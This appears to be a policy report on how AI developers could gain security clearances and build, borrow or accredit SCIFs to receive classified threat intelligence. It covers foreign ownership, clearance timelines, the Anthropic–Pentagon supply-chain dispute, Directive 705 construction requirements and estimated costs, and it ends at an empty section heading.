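At Anthropic, the stakes held by state funds seem to matter more than the stake of any single large holder, because DCSA specifically considers government ownership. DCSA would probably also look at Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake but can elect directors. The trustees arguably have the kind of indirect authority that puts a person on DCSA's list of people to clear or exclude.

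On this evidence, foreign investment looks more likely to take up OpenAI's and Anthropic's time than to disqualify them. The special security agreement and its extra requirement for SCI apply when a foreign interest effectively owns or controls a company, and nothing public suggests that one controls either developer. The process could still take considerable time, because a cleared company must update its form whenever the facts change significantly, and AI developers raise money and sign large foreign contracts far more often than a typical maker of aircraft parts.

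A developer could create a subsidiary for its government work. The rule allows this, and DCSA examines parent and subsidiary separately, but it also considers foreign holdings in the ultimate parent, so the developer's foreign investors would still count. A company can request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, so the engineers who run the developer's main network would have to join the subsidiary or consult for it. Without them, the subsidiary's cleared staff would be unable to fix technical problems.

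### Which employees can get access

Company approval does not clear the staff. Each employee also needs a personal clearance, which starts with a background investigation.

Citizenship is the firmest limit. Under the eCFR text, a non-citizen can receive a limited access authorisation only in rare cases, when a specific government contract urgently needs the person's unusual skills and no suitable US citizen is readily available. The authorisation never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, so a permanent resident who designed the developer's access system could not read an SCI report about a flaw in it. A naturalised citizen can apply like any other citizen.

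The best public figures on where AI researchers come from measure education rather than citizenship. MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's think tank on China, examined researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top-tier researchers working at US institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China, 37% in the United States and about a quarter elsewhere. Some who studied abroad have since become US citizens, and some graduates of US universities are still foreign nationals. No developer seems to have published the citizenship of its security team, but any of them could quickly count it, and that count would be more useful than a national estimate.

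For SCI, the agency that controls the information must also approve access, and some agencies require a polygraph. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 704, which sets the standards for SCI eligibility, requires US citizenship and directs officials to consider whether a foreign power could pressure the applicant's close relatives. A researcher with parents in China could find SCI access harder to get than an ordinary clearance, although agencies judge each case individually.

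A developer also cannot clear a large group as a precaution. The rule requires contractors to keep clearance requests to the minimum needed for their contracts and forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". This weakens the case for an on-site room as a way to respond to classified warnings at any hour, because the company would need enough cleared engineers to cover nights, holidays and several different systems. The sponsor would have to accept that all of them are necessary, even though most might never read a finding.

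### How long clearances take

From July to September 2025, a Secret clearance took 109 days from start to finish against a target of 40, and a Top Secret clearance took 220 days against a target of 75. These figures come from *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a guide on the same recruitment site as Jones's. They are more than a year old and do not cover the separate approval for SCI. ClearanceJobs complained in 2026 that the government still needed better data on where cases get stuck and how many it rejects because of errors.

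Some of these delays overlap. A company may put forward employees for clearance if they need access to prepare a bid while DCSA is still considering the company itself, but they cannot see anything classified until both they and the company are approved. DCSA can also issue interim approvals. An interim personal clearance normally lasts no more than a year, and the agency that controls a compartment decides whether to accept one for SCI.

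OpenAI estimated in 2025 that a facility clearance can take a year or longer, which is a reasonable planning figure for a developer starting from nothing. The White House's June memorandum allows agencies to help companies with personnel vetting, which might shorten the wait, but nobody has published how that help would work. A developer that may want classified findings in 2028 should probably start looking for a sponsor before it receives a warning, although the rules make it hard for a sponsor to show a need that early.

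### Clearance without storing anything on site

A company can hold a non-possessing clearance because section 117.9 separates eligibility to see classified information from approval to store it. SCIF accreditation is separate from both. A developer whose staff read all classified material on government premises would follow the host's procedures there.

This arrangement saves the cost of a room, but the company still needs a sponsor, cleared officers and engineers, and a way to resolve any concerns about foreign ownership. A developer that cannot get enough of the right people cleared will find out before paying to build a room.

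Executive Order 13549, which President Obama signed in 2010, lets an agency sponsor an individual without a classified contract with that person's employer. The order created a programme, managed by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), for sharing classified information with state, local and tribal officials and with people in the private sector. Access normally stops at Secret, but the sponsoring agency can approve Top Secret or SCI in a particular case if it finds a demonstrated and foreseeable need. This is probably the simplest route for a chief security officer who needs to hear a few warnings a year in a government office.

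A later programme addresses cyber threats more directly. Under section 117.22 of the NISPOM rule, which implements Executive Order 13691, DHS can clear people at private companies and share classified information with them to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. DHS does much of the work that a company's facility security officer would otherwise do. The eCFR defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on the country, and gives banks and power plants as examples.

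An AI developer could argue that it belongs to the information technology sector, which is on the government's list of critical sectors. A company whose models run inside hospitals and banks could make this argument more easily than a small research laboratory could. DHS would have to accept the argument, and there is no public sign that a developer has tried making it.

These DHS routes fit the borrowed-room view well, because the government clears a few people and keeps the documents. They also have the same weakness, since most of the engineers who would make the repair still lack clearances.

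### What happened to Anthropic

All of these routes depend on an agency willing to support the company. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how quickly a company can lose that support.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March, ten days after the meeting, the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's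 removal within 180 days.

On 9 March, Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the decision, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also challenged a parallel designation in California and won. The judge found in August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

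The victory did not restore the company's position at the Pentagon. By 11 September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 25 September the Washington court ruled two to one for the department, under a different law from the one at issue in California. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in the department's work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

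On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the company, warning that the ruling would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). By 20 November, the full court had apparently not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force for now.

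The Pentagon's action concerned Anthropic's products rather than a facility clearance, and the reported rulings do not address whether its employees may read classified information. But to grant a clearance, DCSA would have to find that the company poses no unacceptable risk to national security. It is hard to imagine DCSA finding this while its own department maintains that the company's main product does pose such a risk.

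Other parts of the government have been less consistent. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA, which is also part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model when the White House issued its June memorandum. A developer in this position might still find an agency that wants to talk to it, but it would have to rely on that agency staying interested in its models until the dispute ends.

### How section 3(b) could end a clearance

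The June memorandum turned something like the Anthropic dispute into general policy. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former national security officials Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz both connect the memorandum's contract terms with the dispute. Section 3(b) orders agencies to end a company's contracts over a pattern of conduct, but the White House did not define how many incidents make a pattern.

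An agency may end a contract for default, meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Section 3(b) also covers contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Without that coverage, a developer could lose its direct contracts but keep its clearance by working for a cleared partner.

A company that loses its contract may also lose its clearance. Under section 117.9, DCSA may, after consulting the agencies concerned, terminate the clearance of a company that no longer needs access, without finding that it mishandled classified material. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A developer that received threat intelligence under a contract to supply models could lose both the contract and the intelligence over a disagreement about how the military uses the models.

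The one-year exceptions in section 3(b) could prevent this, but the agency head must personally report each one in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. An official who wants to keep briefing an unpopular developer must therefore defend that choice to the White House, possibly every year. No public record shows how many exceptions agencies have granted, or whether any was granted specifically to let a developer hear about threats to its own systems.

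A developer can lower this risk by keeping its security relationship separate from its sales. An agency could sponsor it through a small contract limited to threat sharing, or DHS could sponsor a few individuals. Section 3(b) might still apply to the small contract, but an exception for threat intelligence would be easier to justify if the contract covered nothing else. The separation would help whether the developer reads findings in its own SCIF or elsewhere, but a developer with its own SCIF has more to lose, because if its sponsor withdraws, it may be left with an expensive room it can no longer use for classified work.

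## How a room is designed, built and accredited under Directive 705

Even with a sponsor and a facility clearance, a company can build a SCIF only after the sponsoring agency agrees that the company needs one. The agency's accrediting official then approves the plans, monitors construction and decides whether the finished room may open. Everyone involved works from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

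Suppose a developer rents four floors of an office tower in San Francisco, and the NSA has agreed to sponsor a room where eight cleared engineers can read findings about the company's network. The steps would be much the same for any contractor's SCIF in the United States.

### Concept approval and the accrediting agency

The process starts with concept approval, in which a senior official in the sponsoring agency confirms that the work needs a SCIF. The official will usually ask whether an existing one would do, so the developer would have to explain why its engineers cannot read the findings in an NSA building. It would probably say that they need to check each report against the company's own logs. The developer can support the request with a pre-construction checklist describing the proposed site and its use.

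The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) wants companies to agree their security plans with the accrediting official before anyone designs the room, orders materials or signs contracts. The developer should start talking to the official before it chooses a floor. A company used to fitting out offices quickly could easily build too early and pay for walls that the official won't accept.

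If a company buys a prefabricated room, the accrediting official still has to assess it in the place where it will stand. Some manufacturers advertise containers and modular rooms as ready for accreditation, but NCSC warns that these claims may be inaccurate.

The agency whose SCI will go into the room normally accredits it. The Defense Intelligence Agency accredits rooms for most Pentagon contractors, while the NSA, the CIA and the two agencies responsible for spy satellites and their images accredit rooms for their own contractors. In the example, the NSA would therefore both sponsor and accredit the room.

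DCSA has no part in accrediting a SCIF, but it has recently made storage areas for collateral material much easier to approve. Since January 2026, contractors that follow DCSA's procedures have been able to approve their own open storage areas, an industry member told NISPPAC (2026), the committee through which contractors advise the government on industrial security. This could help a developer whose findings turn out to be Secret with no compartment.

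### Open storage, closed storage and rooms without storage

The developer next has to decide how to store classified material when everyone goes home. In a closed-storage SCIF, staff lock everything in approved safes. In an open-storage SCIF, they can leave papers on desks and classified computers running. Open storage requires a more secure building because an intruder who gets through the wall can reach the material without opening a safe.

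Eight engineers reading reports could probably manage with closed storage. If the room held computers whose drives couldn't be removed and locked up each night, the company would be more likely to need open storage, so it should find out early what equipment the agency intends to connect.

NCSC also allows rooms with lighter requirements, called secure working areas, where people may read, discuss and process SCI but not store it. The table shows how the requirements increase.

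| Kind of room | Where SCI goes when the room is empty | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary secure working area | Out of the room | Nothing special, but sound protection if people discuss SCI |
| Secure working area | To a SCIF or vault, or staff destroy it | Standard acoustic wall and alarm |
| Closed-storage SCIF | Into approved safes in the room | Standard acoustic wall and alarm |
| Open-storage SCIF with security in depth | It may stay out | Standard acoustic wall and alarm |
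| Open-storage SCIF without security in depth | It may stay out | Wall reinforced with steel mesh or plywood, and alarm |

The temporary secure working area deserves more attention from AI developers than it seems to have had. It may host SCI for less than 40 hours a month, and its accreditation lasts at most 12 months. The accrediting official may ask for an alarm, and for a search for listening devices if the room has not been under continuous control at the Secret level. For a developer that expects four findings a year, this could be a sensible option between a borrowed room and a full SCIF. An agency courier could bring a report in the morning and collect it in the evening, and during the day the company's logs would be a short walk away.

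The room must stay locked between classified sessions, and only people with at least a Secret clearance may enter, so the company can't use it for ordinary meetings. To extend the arrangement, the company must present a plan for a permanent working area or a SCIF. The engineers need the same clearances as they would for a SCIF. The arrangement would suit a developer that wants to learn how many findings it will receive before committing to construction.

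### Planning the work

A site security manager oversees security during the construction of a permanent room. The accrediting official decides, based on the size of the project, whether this is a full-time job or an extra duty for somebody already on site. The manager inspects the work regularly, controls who enters and reports any violation to the official within three business days.

The manager's first large task is the Construction Security Plan, which explains how the company will keep anyone from tampering with the room or learning too much about it during construction. The official must approve this plan before the company awards a construction contract, and both the design concept and the final design before building starts. These approvals reduce the risk that the developer will have to make expensive changes at the end, provided that it builds what it submitted.

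Planning also includes a risk assessment, in which the official and the site security manager consider who might attack the room, how, and what the government would lose. NCSC considers it critical to identify the other occupants of the building and of adjacent buildings, although it reminds officials not to collect information on Americans unlawfully. The room may need extra protection if it is near diplomatic premises of a country with strong technical spying abilities. San Francisco has many consulates, including China's, so the developer should expect the subject to come up.

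The developer may not get a full explanation of the room's security requirements. The government's lists of technical threats are classified, and information linking a threat level to a particular SCIF's location is normally classified at the same level. An official might therefore ask for a costly change but be able to explain it only to the company's cleared staff.

A certified TEMPEST technical authority, a government specialist in the signals that equipment gives off, separately reviews the plans and assesses whether the room needs protection against interception. The specialist then sends recommendations to the accrediting official. Early review is important because adding shielding to a finished wall is much more disruptive than fitting it while the wall is open.

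### Workers and materials

American companies should build the room, preferably with US citizens. They may also employ permanent residents and certain other people with protected immigration status, but the accrediting official must then ensure that the Construction Security Plan contains suitable precautions. If a developer wants to use the crew that is refitting the rest of its office, it must first check who is on that crew.

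The plan may include identity checks, random searches, vehicle inspections and a ban on cameras. If the company renovates an existing SCIF, it must put up barriers so that workers cannot see or enter the part still in use. The official can also call for construction surveillance technicians, who watch the workers and look for hidden devices.

Rules on materials are much stricter for SCIFs overseas. NCSC's manual has whole sections on buying those materials, transporting them securely and guarding them in storage. A San Francisco project wouldn't normally face all of that, though the official could ask for some of it if the risk assessment justified it.

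### Walls and openings

The perimeter of a SCIF includes its walls, floor, ceiling, doors and windows, and every opening for a pipe or duct. Most of it would look familiar to an office builder. NCSC's suggested standard wall has metal or wooden studs with sound-absorbing fill between them, one layer of plasterboard on the outside and two on the inside. Each layer is five-eighths of an inch thick, and the whole wall is about five and a half inches thick with metal studs.

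The main difference between a SCIF wall and many office partitions is that the SCIF wall runs from the true floor to the true ceiling. Many office partitions end just above the ceiling tiles, and voices carry through the gap. Builders seal the SCIF wall at the top and bottom, stagger the joints between its inner layers, and finish and paint all of it, including the parts hidden from view.

An open-storage room without security in depth needs stronger walls. Builders either fix steel mesh to the inner side of the studs, fastening it every six inches, or add plywood at least half an inch thick. Floors and ceilings must resist force and sound to the same standard as the walls. This could be difficult in a tower if another tenant is on the floor above, so the developer in the example would do better to put the room on one of its two middle floors, with its own offices above and below.

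A SCIF has only one main door. It needs a government-approved deadbolt and a high-security combination lock, plus a separate access control device for use during the day. The door is solid wood or steel, one and three-quarter inches thick. It closes automatically, and nobody can take it off its hinges from outside. Building codes often require an emergency exit as well. That door has no handle or lock on the outside, and a local alarm sounds whenever anyone opens it.

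NCSC wants designers to minimise or eliminate windows. Any that remain must not open, and must keep outsiders from seeing in or overhearing. A window less than 18 feet above the ground, or above a platform from which somebody could reach it, also needs an alarm and protection against forced entry. Windows on an upper floor may not need these last two measures, and an interior room avoids all the window requirements.

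Air ducts with openings larger than 96 square inches need bars or grilles, unless the opening is less than six inches across in one direction, which is too narrow for a person. Bars must be steel, at least half an inch thick, and welded six inches apart. Builders also install a hatch so that inspectors can check that the bars are still there. Pipes and cables serving other parts of the building should not pass through the SCIF unless the accrediting official approves a way to deal with the risk. Tall buildings have many such pipes near their lifts and stairs, so the developer should check the building's plans before choosing where on the floor to put the room.

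### Sound and alarms

The standard wall should achieve what the manual calls Sound Group 3, meaning that someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Builders generally aim for a sound transmission class (a laboratory measure of how well a wall blocks noise) of at least 45. Rooms with amplified sound, such as those for video conferences, need the stricter Sound Group 4, with a class of at least 50. Doors and ducts tend to be the weak points, which is one reason NCSC recommends a small vestibule at the entrance where space allows.

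Tessa Dutko, a technical security and policy officer at NCSC, told NISPPAC (2025) that inspectors often test soundproofing by doing little more than asking "can you hear me?" through the wall. NCSC planned to require tests with instruments after research into weaknesses in the standard wall types. A developer could commission an instrument test anyway, while the builders are still on site and can fix any sound leaks cheaply.

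Every door in the perimeter has an alarm, and sensors inside the room detect anyone who gets in another way. The company must keep a record of who switches the system off. Guards must respond within five minutes instead of 15 if the room is used for open storage and lacks security in depth.

### Security in depth in a shared building

Security in depth is the credit that an accrediting official gives for protection around the SCIF that makes it likely that someone will notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the room. In the United States it is optional. NCSC accepts several forms, at least one of which must be present, and the official can approve others:

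- a military base, government compound or contractor's compound with its own response force
- a fenced compound with controlled gates
- a building with its own access controls, alarms, and lift and stairwell controls
- controlled offices next to or around the SCIF, protected by an alarm.

A developer in a shared tower cannot use the first two. It could rely on the building's controls, but if the landlord manages them, the developer needs a formal agreement covering them. It would then depend on a landlord who may want to replace the lifts or open a restaurant on the ground floor.

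The developer's own offices look like a better choice. If the developer controls the whole floor and protects it with an alarm, an intruder has to cross that space to reach the SCIF. But AI engineers often work late, and an office alarm does little while people are walking about. The official might reasonably ask what would stop an uncleared employee from spending an hour at the SCIF's wall at midnight. Cameras or a guard on the floor could help.

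Security in depth may not matter much for the room in the example. A closed-storage SCIF in the United States gets the same suggested wall and the same 15-minute alarm response with or without security in depth, which mainly makes open storage easier. A developer in a shared building can therefore avoid much of the difficulty by locking its documents in safes, although the official can still ask for more protection if the neighbours are a serious enough concern.

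### TEMPEST and radio-frequency shielding

A shared building is a bigger problem for TEMPEST, because someone nearby with the right equipment may be able to reconstruct what a computer is processing from the signals it emits. The TEMPEST specialist considers how far those signals travel and how much of the surrounding space the company can inspect for an eavesdropper's equipment. A contractor on a large fenced campus may have a hundred yards of inspectable space on every side, while in a tower another company's office might begin ten feet above the classified computer.

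When the specialist directs it, NCSC requires radio-frequency shielding for SCIFs that process information electronically and would otherwise let too much signal reach the edge of the inspectable space. Builders usually put foil or foil-backed plasterboard inside the wall. Windows may also need treatment, and metal pipes may need grounding or a non-conducting section to stop them carrying signals out.

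A room where people only read paper and talk would therefore not meet the condition for compulsory shielding, but one with classified computers in a city tower quite possibly would. Agencies also differ in how they check rooms. The CIA does not conduct TEMPEST tests of contractors' rooms but will accredit a room built to the standards it provides, according to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025). Contractors working for other agencies have asked to hire their own qualified testers because the government has too few.

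### Inspection, accreditation and withdrawal

When the builders finish, the company completes the Fixed Facility Checklist, a long form that describes the room's walls, doors, alarms, storage and any security in depth. A separate TEMPEST checklist covers the equipment and the signals it gives off. The accrediting official or a delegate then checks the paperwork against the room. Finished plasterboard hides any steel mesh behind it, so the site security manager's inspections and records from the construction period are important, and photographs of the open walls are useful.

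If satisfied, the official accredits the room in writing for a particular use, such as closed storage with discussion, and enters it in the government's inventory of SCIFs. The classified computers need a separate authorisation before anyone may use them.

The official or a delegate inspects the room again at least every five years, and sooner if the threat changes, if the company alters the room, or if its security record raises concerns. The company also does its own inspection every year and must report changes that affect security. AI developers often move teams and remove partitions, so the facilities staff would need to know that they must ask before changing anything near the room.

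An official who finds the room's security unsatisfactory can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. A room that nobody needs any more also loses its accreditation. The company then has to search the safes and furniture for classified material and remove the classified computers before using the space for anything else.

A developer that loses its sponsor may be able to get its room re-accredited. NCSC allows an official to re-accredit a former SCIF if it lost its approval less than a year ago and has been controlled at the Secret level since. If the NSA withdrew in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, the developer could keep the room locked to Secret standards and look for another agency to sponsor it. This would work only if the developer kept its facility clearance.

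### Mitigations and waivers

If builders can't follow the suggested wall design, for example because a structural column is in the way, the accrediting official can approve a mitigation, a different method that gives at least equal protection. The official must document the mitigation, but no waiver is necessary. Some requirements don't allow mitigation. For example, a company can't use an untested combination lock in place of an approved one, even if it seems just as good.

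A room that will fall short of the standard or exceed it needs a waiver, and the accrediting official prepares the request. The waiver for extra security is probably meant to stop each agency from adding its own requirements, which would leave contractors with a different standard for every customer, as they had before 2010.

The distinction between mitigations and waivers also affects who else can use the room, because a waiver to exceed or fall short of the standards removes the assurance that other agencies will accept it. A developer that hopes to hear from several agencies should therefore use mitigations where possible and be wary of an agency that asks for unusual extras.

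### Mutual acceptance and co-use

Even without a waiver, mutual acceptance works less smoothly than the directive suggests. At the 2025 meeting, Kathy Andrews, who chairs the contractors' working group on physical security, asked for a way to arbitrate disputes between agencies over one another's rooms. Dutko acknowledged that one agency may count a layer of protection as security in depth when another does not. In March 2026, Christopher Stolkey of the defence contractor BAE Systems, standing in for Andrews, told NISPPAC that customers still interpreted the rules differently. An article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, attributes the problem to agencies treating SCIFs as property to own and manage, and proposes stronger supervision by the director of national intelligence.

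These complaints come mostly from contractors, who have an interest in fewer requirements. But the NCSC official conceded that the complaints were partly right, and nobody at either meeting seems to have argued that acceptance was working well.

When a second agency wants to use an accredited room, the agencies sign a co-use agreement. The agency that accredited the room stays responsible for it, and the second agency is expected to accept the existing accreditation and any waivers. If the second agency wants additional protection, it should pay for it and get approval first. For example, if the Department of Energy wanted to brief the developer in the NSA-accredited room, it would need an agreement with the NSA before the first document arrived.

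If the developer borrows another contractor's SCIF, the lending company gives up some space and convenience, and its accrediting agency takes on some risk. Both will want to know why the visitors can't meet somewhere else. The terms for ending the arrangement also matter, because a developer that depends on the room could lose it during an investigation.

Findings from several agencies may also belong to different compartments, and some people in the room may not be read in to all of them, so a SCIF can contain compartmented areas. NCSC distinguishes three types. People may only view and process compartmented information on computers in the first, may also discuss it in the second, and may store it in the third. Anyone with free access to a storage area must be read in to every compartment inside.

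With only eight readers, it would be much simpler to read everyone in to every compartment, if the agencies agreed. Otherwise the developer might need a small second room inside the first, approved by the accrediting official with the agreement of the compartment's managers. Privacy screens and careful monitor placement can be enough where people only read from a computer.

### The memoranda of 2025 and 2026

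Anyone planning a SCIF in 2026 will find conflicting advice about a 2028 deadline. Some law firms and builders have described a January 2025 memorandum as a new standard that requires radio-frequency shielding, and a trade association was still giving the 2028 date in July 2026. A later memorandum partly reversed the first, and neither seems to be public. But officials and contractors have discussed the first in enough detail to resolve most of the conflict.

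Agencies had already begun reviewing SCIFs accredited under earlier rules, according to INSA, an association of intelligence contractors and officials. Late in 2024, amid confusion about these older rooms, Andrews complained to NISPPAC (2024) that there was no government-wide policy for applying Directive 705 and the TEMPEST requirements. Agencies were telling contractors different things.

According to NISPPAC's transcript, Dutko described the response at the May 2025 meeting and attributed the memorandum to the director of NCSC rather than the director of national intelligence. The memorandum concerned SCIFs that did not meet the current standards, some of them accredited under directive 6/9 or its predecessor, 1/21. Such rooms made up half or more of all SCIFs. Agencies had 120 days to identify theirs. Each room then needed a plan, by the end of 2025, for meeting the current standards,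 and the plan had to be carried out by the end of 2028.

So the 2028 date was a deadline for bringing old rooms up to an existing standard. It didn't apply to new SCIFs, which have to meet the standard before they open. Version 1.5.1 already required shielding where the TEMPEST specialist directed, so it is wrong to call the standard "new", though the description is understandable from a contractor with a twenty-year-old room and no foil in its walls.

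What probably added to the confusion is that NCSC was also rewriting the standards. Dutko said it was revising all 14 chapters of the Technical Specifications and several of the documents above them. She expected most of the work to be finished by the end of 2025, with the sound-testing standard following in the spring of 2026. The changes under discussion included:

- a fuller method of risk assessment and a common definition of security in depth
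- US citizens only on construction crews, with no exception for permanent residents
- compulsory sound tests with instruments
- a more uniform TEMPEST review and new guidance on fibre-optic cables
- compartmented areas that different programmes would all accept.

A separate draft standard covered data centres where cloud companies handle SCI for the government, but not a developer's ordinary data centres, even those that run valuable models.

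The timetable slipped, and in March 2026 contractors were still waiting for the main implementing standard. Some of the officials responsible had left. Stolkey told NISPPAC that the dates for upgrading old rooms would probably change. He also objected that a draft tool for assessing TEMPEST risk seemed to rate everything as high. He suspected that most security chiefs would spend another million dollars on insider threats, cyber security or their supply chains first. That is a fair point, particularly for AI developers, but a company cannot easily judge how often foreign services intercept stray signals from equipment, since much of the evidence would be classified. A U.S. Senate intelligence bill has a section calling for an estimate of what compliance with Directive 705 would cost.

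The same meeting produced no answer on the citizens-only rule. Lisa Perez, who represented ODNI, was unaware of the proposal, and another contractor had to remind attendees that Dutko had raised it the year before.

NCSC withdrew the compulsory upgrade plans on 4 May 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). The property firm reports that version 1.5.1 remains in force and that a coming revision will apply even to rooms already accredited. Individual sponsors can still press for upgrades in the meantime. Cushman & Wakefield earns money when companies build and lease space, so its advice not to delay deserves some skepticism. Its account of the withdrawal is more credible because it fits what contractors had been told to expect in March. The trade association's 2028 date most likely no longer applied by the time it was repeated in July.

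### What a developer starting now should build to

A developer should design its room to version 1.5.1 and get the accrediting official to confirm in writing both that version and any newer standard the agency has begun to apply. The two memoranda don't change this for a new room. They matter more to a developer that wants to take over or borrow an older SCIF. That developer should ask what rules the room was accredited under and who would pay if the sponsor demanded an upgrade.

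Because the coming revision may apply to existing rooms, some precautions make sense during construction. Using only US citizens on the crew would satisfy both the current rule and the proposed one. An instrumented sound test would show whether the room is likely to pass a future inspection. Shielding may be the most valuable precaution. Stolkey complained that adding it later can mean tearing out a wall, and a company with one small SCIF would have nowhere else to do classified work during the rebuilding.

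The developer shouldn't add shielding on its own initiative, however, because exceeding the standard can require a waiver and make the room harder to share. During the design review, it should ask the TEMPEST specialist to consider foil for both the computers it will start with and those it may want in five years. If the specialist recommends foil, the room is still an ordinary, compliant SCIF. If the room will hold only paper and the specialist sees no need for foil, the developer can reasonably leave it out and accept some risk of having to rebuild.

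## What a room costs and how long it takes

Most published SCIF prices come from firms that make money when somebody builds or leases one. No public audit seems to show what contractors pay, and Congress doesn't seem to have a good figure either, since a Senate bill calls for an estimate of what Directive 705 costs. An expired Army guide and ordinary office prices allow a rough check on the firms' numbers.

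Suppose the developer in San Francisco plans a room of 1,500 square feet. Its eight engineers could work in a smaller one, but this size leaves space for safes, a meeting table, an entrance vestibule and a few more readers later.

### The construction budget

Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), an article in a trade magazine for companies choosing business sites, puts the average cost at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At those prices, the developer's room would cost $525,000 to $1.5 million. The range dates from early 2025 and covers very different projects, from rooms the size of a shipping container to entire buildings. Mile High CRE's *JLL Construction Costs Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that construction costs have since risen, by roughly 5% in a year, which would add $26,000 to $75,000.

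An ordinary office of the same size would cost about $442,500, based on the average of $295 per square foot for a medium-quality fit-out in JLL's *Geopolitical headwinds and structural labor constraints reshape North America office fit-out costs* (2026). The average covers 50 American and Canadian cities, and San Francisco is among the most expensive. The cheapest SCIF in Area Development's range costs only $82,500 more than the average office. That seems too little to pay for soundproof walls, a high-security door, alarms and a site security manager, so the developer should probably ignore the lower end of the range.

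Small rooms also tend to cost more per square foot. According to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), larger SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot, while smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. Plante Moran helps clients acquire SCIF space, so it has an interest in the subject, but the pattern makes sense because a 1,500-square-foot room needs a main door, an alarm system and approved plans just as a 10,000-square-foot room does.

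Roeder (2026), in the Technical.ly news article *What are SCIFs and why is construction booming in Northern Virginia?*, mentions a higher minimum of $1.5 million. This presumably describes typical projects around Washington rather than the smallest room anyone could build. Arlington Economic Development, a local agency that wants businesses to move to the area, supported the reporting.

The best government check on costs is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), which expired in 2014 and was meant for early budgets. It starts with the cost of an ordinary administrative building and adds a percentage for each complication. For an American SCIF of up to 5,000 square feet, the extra construction adds 100% without radio-frequency shielding and 170% with it. Security labour during construction adds another 100% to 150%,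 depending on the shielding and on how much of the work security staff must watch.

The Corps illustrated the method with a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside a brigade headquarters, facing a low or medium threat and needing no shielding. The extra construction came to $202 per square foot, and the security labour to watch the builders came to $227. A company using American workers in an American office tower might need less monitoring, if the accrediting official agreed.

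| 1,500 square feet | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary office, at JLL's average | $442,500 |
| SCIF, at Area Development's range | $525,000 to $1.5 million |
| SCIF without shielding, by the Corps method | $1.3 million to $1.5 million |
| SCIF with shielding, by the Corps method | $1.7 million to $1.9 million |

The last two rows apply the Corps percentages to JLL's office price. The results are approximate because the Corps priced whole new buildings, including foundations and roofs. But the results are close to Technical.ly's minimum and Plante Moran's price for small rooms, which makes all three easier to believe.

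By the same method, shielding accounts for about $350,000 of the total. Installing foil in a wall that is already open might cost much less.

Prices per square foot can also omit some costs. The Pentagon's price guide for military buildings, DoD (2026), excludes the installation of alarms, wiring for electronic security, cybersecurity, and supervision of the work. To estimate the cost of replacing a building, the Pentagon adds 9% for planning and design and 5% for contingencies. If Area Development's prices exclude both, adding them at those rates raises its upper figure from $1.5 million to about $1.7 million.

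A sensible budget for the San Francisco room is therefore $1.5 million to $2 million. A notice from IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, suggests that this is at least the right order of magnitude. *SCIF Space OT* (2026) invited companies to provide, operate and maintain shared SCIF space, and capped all the awards together at $2 million. The notice is weak evidence on construction costs, though, because some bidders may already own suitable rooms.

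### Running costs

Nobody seems to publish running costs for a SCIF this small, so the figures below are rough estimates of what the staff, space and services might cost in San Francisco.

| Item | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| A security officer for the room and a part-time deputy | $250,000 to $350,000 |
| Rent | $100,000 to $150,000 |
| Computers, secure communications and their upkeep | $30,000 to $100,000 |
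| Alarm monitoring, guard response and repairs | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Inspections and technical tests | $10,000 to $25,000 |
| Total | $410,000 to $675,000 |

The company might spend less if the sponsoring agency supplied the computers or if an existing security officer could run the room. If the company already had the space, the rent would not be an added cost. DCSA pays to process the clearances of both the company and its staff, according to Jones, but the company still has to pay its lawyers.

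Over five years of use, the room would cost about $3.6 million to $5.4 million. If the developer received four findings a year, each would cost roughly $180,000 to $270,000 to read, not counting the engineers' time. The total is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on data centres, even though the price per document is high. A single warning about a thief inside the network could justify the whole cost.

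### Competition for builders and secure space

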